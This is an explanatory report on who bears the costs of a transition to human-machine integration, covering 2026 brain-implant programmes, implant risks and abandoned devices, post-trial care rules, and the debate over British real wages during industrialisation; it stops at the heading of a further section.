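# Who bears the costs during the transition to human-machine integration

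## What do human-machine integration and transition costs mean?

Human-machine integration is the close and lasting coupling of a person's thinking or action with a device. The device may be outside the body, like a headband that tracks a worker's attention, or inside the skull, like an implant that lets a paralysed person move a cursor. Transition costs are the losses that people bear between the arrival of a technology and the time when most of them have access to it or have adapted to it. Even if the technology makes a society richer, these losses can fall on people who never benefit from it, because they worked in the wrong trade or were born too early.

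No economy has yet gone through a transition to human-machine integration. *Brain implant rivalry* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that brain implants are only now entering clinical practice, and the people who receive them are patients. *The Rules for Brain Augmentation Arrived Before the Augmentation* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) summarises a report by the research institute RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. The report found no brain-computer interface (BCI), a system that reads brain signals or stimulates the brain to link it with a computer, on sale that robustly lifts anyone above normal human ability in everyday conditions. Any account of who would gain and who would lose is therefore a projection.

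### The range of integration

Cognitive enhancement overlaps with integration but is broader. It includes any intervention that raises memory, attention, learning or reasoning above the level a person would otherwise have. In *Smart Policy*, Bostrom and Roache (2009) count education, caffeine, the World Wide Web and peer-reviewed journals among its forms. In *AI as IA*, Erler and Müller (2025) define enhancement more narrowly, as a change in how a person functions that either lifts them beyond what is normal or adds an ability that normal people lack. A calculator does not qualify because it does the sum without changing its user's own ability at arithmetic. Erler and Müller call the broader category, which includes calculators, "intellectual augmentation".

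The wide definition is more useful for questions about wages, because someone who loses a contract to a faster rival loses it whether the speed came from the rival's neurons or software. How easily a person can adopt a method and later give it up matters more than the source of the speed.

External tools are easy on both counts. In 2009, Bostrom and Roache wrote that tools and memory techniques typically produced large gains on narrow tasks (upwards of 1,000% for some feats of memorisation), while drugs produced gains of perhaps 10 to 20% on a laboratory test but improved performance on many tasks. General-purpose AI has since made the claim that tools help only with narrow tasks look dated.

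Wearable BCIs usually pick up the brain's electrical activity through electrodes in a cap or headband. The wearer can take them off at the end of a shift, but the signal is weaker. Firms already sell focus headbands for office use, according to Nexithon Technologies, and some organisations are trying out BCIs that monitor fatigue in aviation and mining.

Drugs involve no machine, but they are relevant because people take them for the same advantage and healthy people already use them. Estimates of how many do vary widely. *Cognitive gene enhancements and the capitalist meritocracy* gives a range of 2% to 45.6% across international samples, and *Individual differences and motives for the acceptance of cognitive enhancement* cites estimates from 2.3% to 55%, with students surveyed most often. The variation probably reflects differences in samples and questions at least as much as differences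 in behaviour. The second paper also describes consumer devices that pass a weak current through the scalp, and a community of hobbyists who build their own.

A brain implant is a BCI that a surgeon places inside the skull or in a blood vessel of the brain. It reads signals more precisely than a headband can, but is far harder to give up. GAO's *Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2024), a technology assessment by the audit agency of the US Congress, covers only systems that read signals to control a device and excludes stimulation, so its scope is somewhat narrower than the definition above. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers it feasible to extend BCIs from patients to the general population and sees a possible "merger" of human and machine cognition later, though products now on sale are far from that.

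Some interventions work only before birth. Better nutrition in pregnancy is available today, while changing the genes that govern brain development is still prospective. Neither is a form of human-machine integration, but they are the extreme case of being born too early, because an adult can never have them at any price.

### Four kinds of cost, and who could bear them

**Lost jobs and wages.** Displacement is the loss of a job or trade because a technology now does the work or lets fewer people do it. Enhancement could cause it without replacing anyone directly. If one enhanced draughtsman produces as many drawings as three used to, and demand does not grow, two draughtsmen have to find other work. The loss falls hardest on incumbents, the people already in the occupation, who have spent years on skills that may earn them little elsewhere. Entrants, who would have joined later, also lose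 out if the trade was a good one, but they have invested much less in it and can choose another.

Wages can fall even where jobs survive. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) uses a formal model that separates workers for whom AI can substitute from other workers. In one case, the substitutable workers' wage falls in absolute terms, not just relative to other wages, while AI is spreading. Some of them find work producing AI, but that industry uses too little of their labour to make up for the demand lost elsewhere. Applying this model of AI to implants means assuming that an enhanced colleague competes with an unenhanced one much as software competes with workers, which seems plausible for routine output but doubtful for work that people do in teams.

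**Falling behind enhanced competitors** is a cost to non-users that can arise without layoffs. GAO gives the example of a BCI that types from brain signals with the help of a predictive language model. It could restore lost function to a user with a disability, but it could also let another user finish an exam well before everyone else. Some of that second benefit is positional, meaning that it comes from being ahead and vanishes when everyone has the device. If the whole class buys one, the ranking may stay the same even though every family has paid. How much of the benefit is positional is an open question. Bostrom and Roache would put the share low. They point out that higher cognitive ability is associated with fewer accidents, lower mortality and more cooperation in experiments, none of which depends on outranking anybody. But these are correlations among people whose abilities differ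 for reasons other than enhancement.

Some non-users decline a BCI and some cannot pay for one, while Erler and Müller note that others may get less from it because their brain activity differs from other people's. The Next Web's *Brain-computer interfaces could create a new digital divide* warns that enhancement could become an entry requirement for education or employment, which would shut out people who decline. Erler and Müller are less troubled than most by employers who require a headset, though an implant is different because it affects bodily integrity. They suggest that a mandatory headset may be no worse in itself than mandatory training, and treat privacy and freedom from interference with one's own thoughts as separate objections. The comparison is fair with regard to effort, but workers who leave a job keep their training and may well have to give up the headset and its data.

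Early users bear most of **the price and bodily risk of the device**. Surgery can cause bleeding, infection and brain damage. GAO's experts described participants whose implants were removed after a trial because nobody would fund further support, and others who kept their implants but could no longer use them outside the laboratory. An implant may also rule out certain medical care, such as an MRI scan, for life. In *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, Tu (2026) finds the evidence thin, with small and sometimes overlapping groups of patients and incomplete long-term follow-up. People with implants have begun to write their own terms, and BCI Pioneers Coalition's *OUR BCI* (2026) makes recommendations that include compensation and post-trial care. Later users will get a safer device partly because earlier users took these risks, but the market does not compensate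 the earlier users for that benefit.

**Public spending.** Taxpayers bear costs when the state funds research, insures devices or supports people who have lost their work. GAO observes that shared manufacturing facilities could take considerable public money to build, and that a device may be too expensive for many patients unless Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older and some disabled people, covers it. Bostrom and Roache argue that if enhancement brings large social benefits, it could be efficient to subsidise it for the poor, as states already subsidise schooling. When a government borrows for any of this, later generations repay part of the debt, though they may also benefit from the spending.

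A subsidy shifts the price of a device from the user to taxpayers, and unemployment benefits do the same with part of a lost wage. Counting both the original loss and the public payment that covers it would therefore count the same loss twice. Bodily risk is different because it stays with the person exposed to it, even if they receive money as compensation.

### How an average can rise while a group loses

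A made-up town can illustrate the economic terms used to measure these costs. The town has 100 workers, each earning $40,000 a year. Thirty of them start using a new device, and their pay rises by half. Fifty do work that the device does not affect. The other twenty compete with the device's users and have to accept $30,000. Over the same period, prices rise by 5%.

| Group | Workers | Pay before | Pay after | Pay after, at the old prices |
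|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the device | 30 | $40,000 | $60,000 | $57,100 |
| Untouched by it | 50 | $40,000 | $40,000 | $38,100 |
| Compete with users | 20 | $40,000 | $30,000 | $28,600 |
| Average | 100 | $40,000 | $44,000 | $41,900 |

The last column shows the real wage, which is pay adjusted for the prices of what workers buy. The average has risen by almost 5%, a modest gain that hides most workers' losses. Of the 100 workers, 70 are worse off than before, and 20 of them have lost more than a quarter of what their pay could buy.

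The labour share is the part of total income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital or land. It can fall even when workers' total pay rises. Suppose the town's total income rose from $6 million before the device to $7.5 million after, and workers' pay rose from $4 million to $4.4 million. The labour share would fall from 67% to 59%, while the owners' income would rise by more than half.

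The town example shows a single moment, but transitions take decades, so it helps to think in cohorts, groups of people born, or entering work, in the same period. If real wages recover after 40 years, a worker who was 45 at the start gets nothing from the recovery, and the average over the whole period doesn't show this.

Economists compare a loss now with a gain much later by using present value, which is the worth today of a stream of future gains or losses, with later years discounted. At a discount rate of 3% a year, $10,000 that arrives in 30 years is worth about $4,100 today. At 1% it is worth about $7,400. The choice of rate can therefore determine whether a transition looks worthwhile, and economists disagree about the right rate. A more basic problem is that the losers and winners may be different people. Present value describes a trade when one person gives up money today for more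 money later, but no trade takes place when a weaver bears the loss and the weaver's great-grandchild receives the gain.

### Why use history, and where the analogy may fail

There is no enhanced economy to observe, so the alternatives are formal models, which depend on their makers' assumptions, and earlier technologies, whose transitions are over. Historians can follow an occupation over several cohorts, from before the machine until after the last hand worker. Because people at the time recorded wages, prices and employment, claims about who lost can be checked. According to *AI and the Economy* (2026), major innovations repeatedly displaced some occupations, created others and changed the skills that employers wanted. The timing was often bad for workers. In the best-known case, which the economic historian Robert Allen named Engels' pause, British output per worker rose faster than real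 wages for decades.

Applying such evidence to enhancement assumes that a device that lets one person do the work of several affects the demand for workers in much the same way whether it is on a factory floor or in someone's head. There are at least two reasons to doubt that.

An implant changes the worker as well as the workplace. A power loom stayed in the mill, and the mill owner paid for it, repaired it and took the loss when a better one came out. With an implant, all of these costs could fall on the employee, and an upgrade might not even be possible, since GAO reports that nobody yet knows whether scarring will prevent the replacement of a worn-out device. Industrial wage series include no comparable costs, so a projection from wages alone would understate what users pay. However, enhanced employees would take their new abilities to their next employer, which might give them more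 bargaining power than machine-minders ever had. In that respect an implant is more like schooling than a loom, although unlike a diploma it needs servicing by a company that may go bankrupt.

The other doubt is that AI may do the work instead. *AI and the Economy* stresses that AI, unlike many earlier technologies, reaches the cognitive tasks of educated and highly skilled people. These are the tasks that cognitive enhancement would improve. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) adds that autonomous systems able to run whole business processes could speed up a shift of national income from labour to capital, though it calls the evidence so far mixed and notes that most of it predates such systems. Enhancement raises someone's pay only as long as employers still need a person for the job. An accountant who had surgery and paid for an implant that doubled their speed would still lose the job if software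 took over the accounts for almost nothing that same year.

Erler and Müller expect the same pressure to push people towards integration, because the more AI threatens to make humans obsolete, the stronger the case for merging with it. Elon Musk gives the same reason for developing implants. Both arguments can be true, in which case demand for implants could rise just as the wages people can earn with them fall. If so, the industrial past is probably a better guide to the losses of a transition than to the recovery, since wages recovered in economies that kept creating new work for people.

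## What can brain implants and cognitive enhancers do in 2026, and who carries the risk?

In 2026, brain implants let some people with paralysis move a cursor, close a robotic glove or speak through a computer, and one device has reached the market, in China. No implant has yet improved a healthy person's cognition, and the drugs and electrical currents that healthy people use to sharpen their minds have shown small effects or none in trials. For now, the bodily risk of implants falls on a very small group of patients. Tu cites a review of long-term trials from 1998 to 2023 that counted 67 people with implants, and the two largest programmes have since roughly doubled that number.

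### From brain activity to a command

When someone with a severed spinal cord tries to close a hand, the motor cortex (the part of the brain that controls movement) still becomes active, but its signals can't get past the injury. An implant in or near the motor cortex picks up these signals and passes them to a machine.

Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses. Nearby electrodes register small changes in voltage, which a chip amplifies and converts into numbers. Software then reduces these numbers to a few features. For electrodes inside the brain tissue, the usual feature is how many pulses each one registers in a short interval, perhaps 20 milliseconds. Electrodes further away can't distinguish the pulses of single neurons, so the software measures the strength of the signal in certain frequency bands.

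Next comes calibration. The user watches a cursor move and tries to move along with it, while the software learns which features go with which movements. In the simplest version it fits a weighted sum:

horizontal speed = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

Here f₁ is the feature from the first electrode, w₁ is the weight it was given during calibration, and n is the number of electrodes. A second sum gives the vertical speed. The software calculates both speeds many times a second, and the user corrects mistakes by eye, as with a mouse. For speech, the software estimates which sounds the person is trying to make, and a language model finds the most likely words. The weights become less accurate as the signals drift. Systems that rely on the pulses of single neurons typically need frequent recalibration, according to *Signal properties and stability of a chronically implanted endovascular brain computer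 interface*.

Some of the output comes from the software rather than the brain. Synchron, whose implant sits in a blood vessel, has added OpenAI models that suggest replies suited to the conversation, so the user can pick one instead of spelling it out. 虎嗅网's *Synchron因第二代Stentrode引线性能问题暂停美澳加多中心临床试验患者入组* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, mentions the feature. Suggested replies greatly help a person who can manage only a few clicks a minute, but they would do little for a healthy person, who can already use the same models with a keyboard.

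### Three places to put the electrodes

Electrodes placed closer to the neurons pick up a better signal but generally require more invasive surgery. The American companies Neuralink and Paradromics insert electrodes into the brain tissue, where they can record individual neurons. The surgeon has to open the skull and the dura, the tough membrane around the brain, and the electrodes may injure small blood vessels as they go in.

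Surface arrays lie on the brain or on the dura and pick up the combined activity of many neurons. NEO, from the Shanghai company Neuracle, rests on the dura and doesn't pierce the brain (Space Daily, *China approved the world's first commercial brain implant before Neuralink*, 2026).

A doctor can implant Synchron's Stentrode without making a hole in the skull. The doctor threads a mesh tube with 16 electrodes up through the jugular vein in the neck and into a large vein that runs over the brain beside the motor cortex. A lead runs back down to a unit under the skin below the collarbone, according to *Brain-computer interface*, an update for clinicians. The electrodes record through the wall of the vein, and the doctor can only place them where a vein runs. An analysis of ten users, which 虎嗅网 summarises, found stronger signals in people whose array covered more of the primary motor cortex.

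*Emerging Neural Recording and Neurostimulation Technologies Based on Brain–Computer Interface* describes the vein route as markedly less invasive, with shorter recovery and fewer complications from the procedure. Tu thinks there is too little evidence to rank the designs. The vein route avoids the risks of opening the skull, but it adds others. Participants in SWITCH, the first human trial of the Stentrode, took two anti-clotting drugs for three months and then aspirin until the end of the first year. Nobody knows yet how easily a surgeon could remove the device after a decade.

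### The main programmes

| Programme | Position of electrodes | Users | Main purpose | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEO (Neuracle) | On the dura | 32 in trials, paying patients since July 2026 | Grasping with a robotic glove | Approved for sale in China |
| N1 (Neuralink) | In brain tissue | More than 30 | Computer control, speech | Cleared to begin a pivotal trial in the US |
| Stentrode (Synchron) | In a vein | 10 with the first version | Basic computer control | Enrolment for the second version on hold |
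| Connexus (Paradromics) | In brain tissue | First user in June 2026 | Speech, computer control | Early feasibility study in the US |

China's regulator approved the brain implant NEO on 13 March 2026 for people paralysed by spinal cord injuries. Four months later, surgeons at Huashan Hospital in Shanghai implanted it in the first commercial patient, who had been unable to grasp objects since a car accident ten years earlier. China Daily's *BCI implant offers hope to paralyzed patients* (2026) reports that the hospital had tested the system with 11 other institutions. NEO only detects that the user is thinking about moving the hand, and a glove makes the movement.

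Neuralink announced in November 2026 that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared LINK, a pivotal trial, the kind of study a company uses to seek permission to sell a device. People with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, may be eligible. *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, by Silverman, notes that the device remains investigational and that the company has not announced how many people will take part or for how long. The device's first user, Noland Arbaugh, profiled in Vance's *The Merge*, controls a cursor with it. In 2024 Neuralink put Arbaugh's best score at about 8 bits per second, a measure that combines the speed and accuracy of hitting targets on a screen. The company's engineers scored about 10 with a mouse. A smaller Neuralink study, VOICE, focuses on speech.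 It plans to enrol six people, according to the registry data that Veeva republishes.

News emerged on 12 November 2026 that Synchron had stopped enrolling patients for its second-generation Stentrode in the US, Australia and Canada because of a problem with the lead between the electrodes and the electronics inside the body. 虎嗅网 reports that Synchron has found no safety hazard and that the FDA did not ask for the pause. The company is also cutting staff. The first version has a decent record, though a small one. All six participants in COMMAND, its US trial, went a year without a serious device-related event affecting the brain or blood vessels, according to Fierce Biotech's *Synchron’s brain-computer interface clears year-long safety study*. The longest-serving user has had the implant for more than five years.

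Paradromics is the latest of the four to put its implant in people. In September 2026 it announced that its first participant, a woman in her sixties with a motor neuron disease, had used Connexus to speak in her own words on a live call with her grandchildren. The company quotes two sentences that the system decoded without a mistake, but two examples don't establish an error rate. In August the FDA had cleared a way for users to connect their own laptops, tablets and phones. *FDA expands device compatibility for Paradromics' brain-computer interface* (Shryock, 2026) presents this as a step towards everyday use.

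NeuroXess, also in Shanghai, uses a dense array of electrodes on the surface of the brain. In *Real-time decoding of full-spectrum Chinese using brain-computer interface*, Qian and colleagues (2025) used 256 electrodes to identify which of 394 Mandarin syllables a person was reading aloud, with a median accuracy of 71%. The participant could speak normally, so the result shows that syllables can be decoded from brain activity, but not how well the method would work for someone who can't speak.

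The best measured speech performance comes from BrainGate, a group of American universities and hospitals. *An Accurate and Rapidly Calibrating Speech Neuroprosthesis* (Card et al., 2024) reports 97.5% of words correct with a vocabulary of 125,000 words, for Casey Harrell, a man with ALS. In conversation Harrell managed about 32 words a minute, which is a large gain for someone who had lost intelligible speech but about a fifth of the speed of ordinary English conversation. By June 2026 he could talk for twelve hours at a stretch, according to Space Daily's *A brain-computer interface has, for the first time, restored fluent everyday speech* (2026).

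### How far this is from enhancement

These trials recruit people with severe impairments and measure how much function the implant restores, so they don't test enhancement. The speeds still matter for healthy people, because an implant that types or points more slowly than a keyboard and mouse gives no advantage at work to someone who can use them. That could change quickly, since decoders are software and software has been improving fast.

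The closest thing to evidence that brain implants can enhance cognition comes from people with epilepsy who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. In *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, Hampson and colleagues (2018) stimulated the hippocampus, a structure needed for forming memories, with patterns modelled on each patient's own activity. Scores on memory tests rose by roughly 35%. In *Closed-loop stimulation of temporal cortex rescues functional networks and improves memory*, Ezzyat and colleagues (2018) stimulated the brain when it seemed about to fail to store a word, and recall improved by about 15%. Epilepsy often damages memory, so part of these gains may be repair, and the results don't show what the same stimulation would do for healthy people.

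The companies are also considering enhancement. Neuralink plans to explore voluntary implants for healthy people once it has shown consistent safety in patients, according to Contrary Research, an investment research firm. Paradromics says its platform is designed to "restore and enhance human capabilities", and its chief executive expects users to query and control AI models through it soon. A surgeon can justify opening the skull of a person who can't speak, but doing so for a healthy person would require a much larger benefit or a much safer operation, and probably both.

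### Drugs, currents and embryos

Trials of other enhancers usually report an effect size, which is the difference between the average scores of the treated and comparison groups divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. An effect size of 0.2 would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 58th.

Stimulants have effects of about that size. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts et al., 2020) pooled placebo-controlled trials. Methylphenidate, sold as Ritalin, had an overall effect of 0.21, with larger gains in recall (0.43) and sustained attention (0.42). Modafinil, a drug for sleep disorders, had an overall effect of 0.12 in people who were not sleep-deprived. Amphetamine had no detectable effect.

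Laboratory tests of recall differ greatly from everyday work, though, and the drugs may worsen performance on harder tasks. In *Not so smart?*, Bowman and colleagues (2023) gave 40 healthy people methylphenidate, modafinil, dexamphetamine and a placebo on different days and asked them to pack the most valuable set of items into a bag with a weight limit. People tried harder on the drugs, spending more time and making more moves, but their moves were worse. Those who had done better than average on the placebo tended to drop below average on methylphenidate. The sample was small, but the result fits the common suspicion that stimulants increase motivation more than ability, which would help most with dull work.

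The evidence that weak electrical currents through the scalp improve cognition is stronger for alternating current than for direct current. *Quantitative Review Finds No Evidence of Cognitive Effects in Healthy Populations From Single-Session Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation* (Horvath, Forte and Carter, 2015) pooled studies of direct current and found no evidence that a single session affects cognition in healthy people, although other researchers dispute how the studies were pooled. Alternating current stimulation (tACS) is meant to influence the brain's own rhythms. *A meta-analysis suggests that tACS improves cognition in healthy, aging, and psychiatric populations* (Grover and colleagues, 2023) pooled 102 studies with almost 2,900 participants and found modest to moderate gains. An earlier experiment by the same group gave 150 people aged 65 to 88 twenty minutes of tACS on four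 consecutive days, and their memory was still better a month later. I would put more weight on that experiment if other laboratories had repeated it at the same size.

Embryo selection applies only to couples who use IVF. A laboratory reads the DNA of several embryos and gives each a polygenic score, which adds up the small statistical effects of many genetic variants, and the parents choose the highest. The expected gain in IQ points is roughly

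gain = i × r × 15/√2

where i is how far the best of the batch stands above its average, in standard deviations, r is the correlation between the score and IQ, 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, and √2 reflects the fact that siblings' scores vary less than strangers' do. With five embryos (i = 1.16) and a score that explains 5% of the variation in IQ (r = 0.22), the gain is a little under 3 points. Karavani and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, arrived at about 2.5 points, an effect size of 0.17. They also checked the method for height in 28 large families with grown children, and the child with the top score was the tallest in only about a quarter of them. Better scores would raise the figure, and some companies now advertise larger gains, but the children are too young for anyone to test that.

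### Who pays

In a trial, the sponsor pays for the device and the surgery. *How Much Does Neuralink Cost in 2026?* (Hale, 2026) explains that Neuralink has no price yet and its participants pay nothing. Investors, who have put $345 million into Synchron alone, therefore carry most of the financial risk. Taxpayers carry some too, since the US National Institutes of Health supported the COMMAND trial. Participants contribute time, and U-M Health, the hospital system that implanted the first Connexus, will follow its patient for six years.

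China has gone furthest in arranging payment after approval. In March 2025 its National Healthcare Security Administration, which runs public health insurance, created separate price items for implanting a BCI, removing one and fitting a non-invasive one. Hubei province then set the fees at 6,552 yuan (about $900) for implantation, 3,139 yuan for removal and 966 yuan for a fitting. These fees cover the hospital's work but not the device, which is likely to cost far more. A price item allows a hospital to charge for a procedure but does not require public insurance to reimburse it. Some commercial health insurance already covers NEO, according to China Daily. Patients without such a policy may have to pay much of the cost themselves.

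### What early users risk

BrainGate has the longest safety record for electrodes in brain tissue. Its investigators followed 14 people for a total of 12,203 days and recorded 68 device-related adverse events, six of them serious. That is about one event per person every six months, and a serious one every five or six years. About half were skin problems around the incision or the connector that passed through the scalp, a part newer wireless implants don't have. No participant had a device-related infection inside the skull that required hospital treatment. For surface electrodes, *Advancing stroke rehabilitation* gives an infection risk of 1 to 3% and a symptomatic bleeding risk of up to 4%. In SWITCH, Tu counts eight mild effects among four people, half of them bruising at the incision. Studies of 14 and four people are too small to reveal a complication that affects one user in a hundred.

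Devices also wear out or shift. Researchers examined 980 electrodes from arrays that three people had carried for two and a half to six years, and found damage to coatings, insulation and tips. Within weeks of Arbaugh's surgery, some of the fine threads that carry Neuralink's electrodes pulled back from his brain, and his control of the cursor deteriorated until engineers rewrote the software. *Multifunctional material platforms for neural interfaces* reports that scar tissue can bind a device to the brain, so removing it can tear nerve tissue or cause bleeding, and that the industry has no agreed standard for the operation.

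A user can lose the benefit of an implant even if nothing breaks. A woman with ALS in the Dutch city of Utrecht used a surface implant at home for almost seven years, and for more than three of those years it was her only way to start a conversation. Control then became unreliable, and she stopped using it seven and a half years after the operation, although engineers identified no technical fault. Tu counts such a loss as a safety matter when the user has no alternative. This risk is greater when an implant works well, because the user comes to depend on it more.

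### The Argus II and other abandoned devices

Second Sight Medical Products, a Californian company, sold the Argus II retinal implant to people who had gone blind from retinitis pigmentosa, an inherited disease that destroys the retina's light-sensing cells. A camera in a pair of glasses sent video to a wearable processor, which passed signals to 60 electrodes on the retina. Users saw patches and flashes of light, which helped some find a doorway or the edge of a pavement. European regulators cleared the device in 2011 and the FDA in 2013. It cost about $150,000, not including surgery and training.

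More than 350 people had Second Sight's implants when Strickland and Harris investigated the company in *Their Bionic Eyes Are Now Obsolete and Unsupported* (2022). Second Sight had stopped making the Argus II in 2019 to focus on an implant for the visual part of the brain. In March 2020 it laid off most of its employees and nearly went out of business. Users lost access to repairs, replacement parts, software upgrades and the specialists who had helped them learn to use the system, and several found out only when they needed support. One man's processor broke, and he had to find a spare through other patients and doctors. When another user, Ross Doerr, needed a scan to rule out a brain tumour, his doctors wanted an MRI but couldn't get the information they needed about the implant, so they used a less informative CT scan.

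In August 2022 the company merged with Nano Precision Medical, which was developing drug-releasing implants. The combined company, Vivani Medical, moved the vision work into a subsidiary called Cortigent. Shareholders therefore kept a stake in any future development of the technology, while users were left with a device that worked until a part failed, or had surgery to remove it.

Similar things have happened with implants other than Argus II. *Abandoned*, Drew's (2022) investigation for *Nature*, describes how Autonomic Technologies closed in 2019, after more than 700 people had received its stimulator for cluster headaches. NeuroVista, which made an implant that warned of epileptic seizures, ran out of money during a trial in Australia. One participant, Rita Leggett, had come to feel that she and the device were one. She and her husband tried to buy it, but she had to have it removed.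 *How I became myself after merging with a computer* (Gilbert, Ienca and Cook, 2023) asks whether the removal infringed her human rights. By contrast, after the French company Pixium Vision became insolvent, the American firm Science Corporation bought its retinal implant in 2024 and continued developing it. What happens to users depends a good deal on whether a buyer thinks the technology has a future.

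### What the rules on post-trial care require

The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's statement of research ethics, has the clearest requirement for care after a trial. Under its 2024 version, sponsors and researchers must arrange before a trial begins for participants to keep receiving a treatment they still need, if the trial has found it beneficial and reasonably safe. Sponsors may leave this to a health system or government, ethics committees can approve exceptions, and the declaration is not itself law.

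Binding rules mostly concern disclosure. FDA regulations require researchers to tell participants in studies with more than minimal risk whether compensation or treatment is available for injuries, but the consent rules don't require anyone to provide either. EU medical device law requires researchers to explain what follow-up participants will get if they leave a study early. Tu reads the literature on consent and abandonment as an argument for arranging technical support, removal and a fallback in advance, but finds no universal legal rule in it.

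Even a strict duty of post-trial care would not have covered most Argus II users, who had bought an approved product outside a trial. It would also help little if the sponsor had no money. If a company had to set aside funds at the time of each operation, out of its creditors' reach, those funds could pay for repairs or removal after the company collapsed. This would also raise the price of the device, and so shift part of the risk from the first users to investors, insurers and later buyers.

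## Did British workers gain or lose while industry mechanised?

Economists studying how new technology changes a whole workforce's pay most often look at Britain between about 1770 and 1860, when machines took over spinning and then weaving, and steam power spread slowly through mines, mills and railways. The main estimates all show that the average wage bought more at the end of this period than at the start, but they differ on how much more, when the gain came, and whether the owners of capital grew rich at the workers' expense.

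### Allen's case for a pause

In 1845 Friedrich Engels wrote that England's industrialists "grow rich on the misery of the mass of wage earners". In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) argued that Engels had described the preceding decades fairly accurately. British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while the real wage rose by only 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and the real wage by 123%.

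The 12% comes from the economic historian Charles Feinstein, who in the 1990s reconstructed British earnings and prices for the period. He also measured living standards more broadly, allowing for unemployment, the number of dependants in a family and the extra costs of town life. On that measure, the average working-class family was less than 15% better off in the 1850s than in the 1780s.

Allen explains the pause by a shortage of capital. New machines and methods made each worker more productive, which had much the same effect on the economy as adding workers. It increased the need for machines, houses and canals, and there weren't enough of them. The return on capital rose from about 10% a year in the late 18th century to more than 20% by the middle of the 19th. Employers could do little to substitute labour for capital. Allen estimates an elasticity of substitution of about 0.2, which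 means that if wages fell by 10% relative to the cost of capital, firms would use only about 2% less capital per worker.

The money for new capital had to come from somebody's savings. Household budgets from the period indicate that workers on average saved nothing, so Allen's model has only two sources of investment:

investment = 0.196 × profits + 0.138 × land rents

A shift of £100 from wages to profits would add almost £20 to investment. As profits grew, investment rose from about 6% of national income in 1760 to 11% in the 1830s and 1840s. By about 1850 the stock of capital had caught up with the technology, and wages began to rise in line with output. On this account, workers in the early 19th century in effect paid for their grandchildren's higher wages, without being consulted.

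Allen also ran the model with one factor removed at a time. With productivity growth held at its pre-industrial rate, neither output per worker nor inequality rose. Without population growth, wages stayed close to output and the pause in wage growth disappeared. But the population grew just as fast after 1860, when wages were rising strongly, so population growth alone can't have caused the pause.

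The model reproduces Allen's wage data well, including the timing of the recovery, which he did not assume. But he assumed that labour's share of national income fell from 68% in 1770 to 58% in 1860, and the low elasticity follows from assumptions of that kind. If labour's share did not fall, there was no such decline for the model to explain.

### A smaller gap, and a choice of price index

Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, re-examined the question using newer annual estimates of British output. Output per worker rose only 15.9% between 1770 and 1820, despite the period's famous inventions. Real consumption earnings, which are workers' pay divided by the cost of living, rose 11.6%. Earnings lagged only slightly because output per worker had grown so little. By 1840 the gap had widened, with output per worker up 43.9% since 1770 and real consumption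 earnings up 27.1%, but it had mostly closed by 1850.

Crafts argues that growth was slow because the new machines had reached so little of the economy. Textiles, metals and machine-making employed only 13.4% of workers even in 1851, and steam added about 0.02 percentage points to annual growth in output per worker between 1800 and 1830.

Whether capital took a growing slice of national income is a separate matter, and the answer depends heavily on a price index. Labour's share is total wages divided by national income. If w is the average money wage, L the number of workers, p the price level and Y real output, then

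labour's share = (w × L) / (p × Y) = (w/p) / (Y/L)

The share therefore rises when the real wage grows faster than output per worker, and falls when it grows more slowly. If the share is known for one year, it can be calculated for any other from the growth of these two quantities.

The difficulty is with p, which must be the GDP deflator, a price index for everything the economy produces, because it converts output into money in the formula. Allen had no annual series for the deflator in 2009, so he divided wages by the cost of living. The two indices diverged because cotton cloth, which Britain exported in large amounts, was quickly getting cheaper, while workers spent much of their pay on food and rent. The amount of bread a week's wages could buy did not rise much, even as the amount of cloth kept growing.

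Whether labour's share rose or fell between 1800 and 1840 depends on the price index used to adjust wages. Both economists put the share at 55.8% in 1800. Over the next 40 years, output per worker grew by a factor of 1.264. Wages divided by the GDP deflator grew by a factor of 1.342, which gives a labour share of 55.8 × 1.342 / 1.264, or 59.2%, in 1840. The same money wages divided by the cost of living grew by a factor of only 1.163, which gives 51.3%.

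| Year | Output per worker (1770 = 100) | Pay ÷ cost of living (1770 = 100) | Pay ÷ GDP deflator (1770 = 100) | Labour's share, Crafts | Labour's share, Allen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1770 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 61.0% | 56.5% |
| 1800 | 113.8 | 109.3 | 104.2 | 55.8% | 55.8% |
| 1820 | 115.9 | 111.6 | 112.2 | 59.0% | 48.3% |
| 1840 | 143.9 | 127.1 | 139.8 | 59.2% | 49.0% |
| 1860 | 164.1 | 154.7 | 167.1 | 60.2% | 44.4% |

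Crafts is right about which index belongs in the formula. Allen's cross-check needs no price index because it compares wages and national income in the money of the day. It showed labour's share falling from 50% in 1801 to 45% in 1841, but it used older estimates of national income, which the newer series has replaced. For 1860, combining the cost-of-living series with the newer output figures still gives a share of about 55%, more than ten points above Allen's 44.4%, so much of the gap must come from differences in the data other than the price index.

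Most other estimates are closer to Crafts's. Allen himself later used contemporaries' tables of social classes to calculate labour's share, and got 56.6% for both 1798 and 1846. A large and lasting fall in labour's share now looks unlikely. Profits rose from 17.2% of national income in 1770 to 31.3% in 1860 on Crafts's figures, but land rents fell from 21.8% to 8.5%. The new industrialists seem to have gained mainly at the expense of landlords.

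Atkinson (2025), in *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI*, cites the steady labour share against the idea that capitalists captured most of the gains. The steady share is good evidence against that idea, but much weaker evidence that workers' lives improved quickly. A mill hand who made cloth for export and lived on bread got little from cheaper cloth, regardless of labour's share.

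### Why estimates of pay range from 12% to 46.5%

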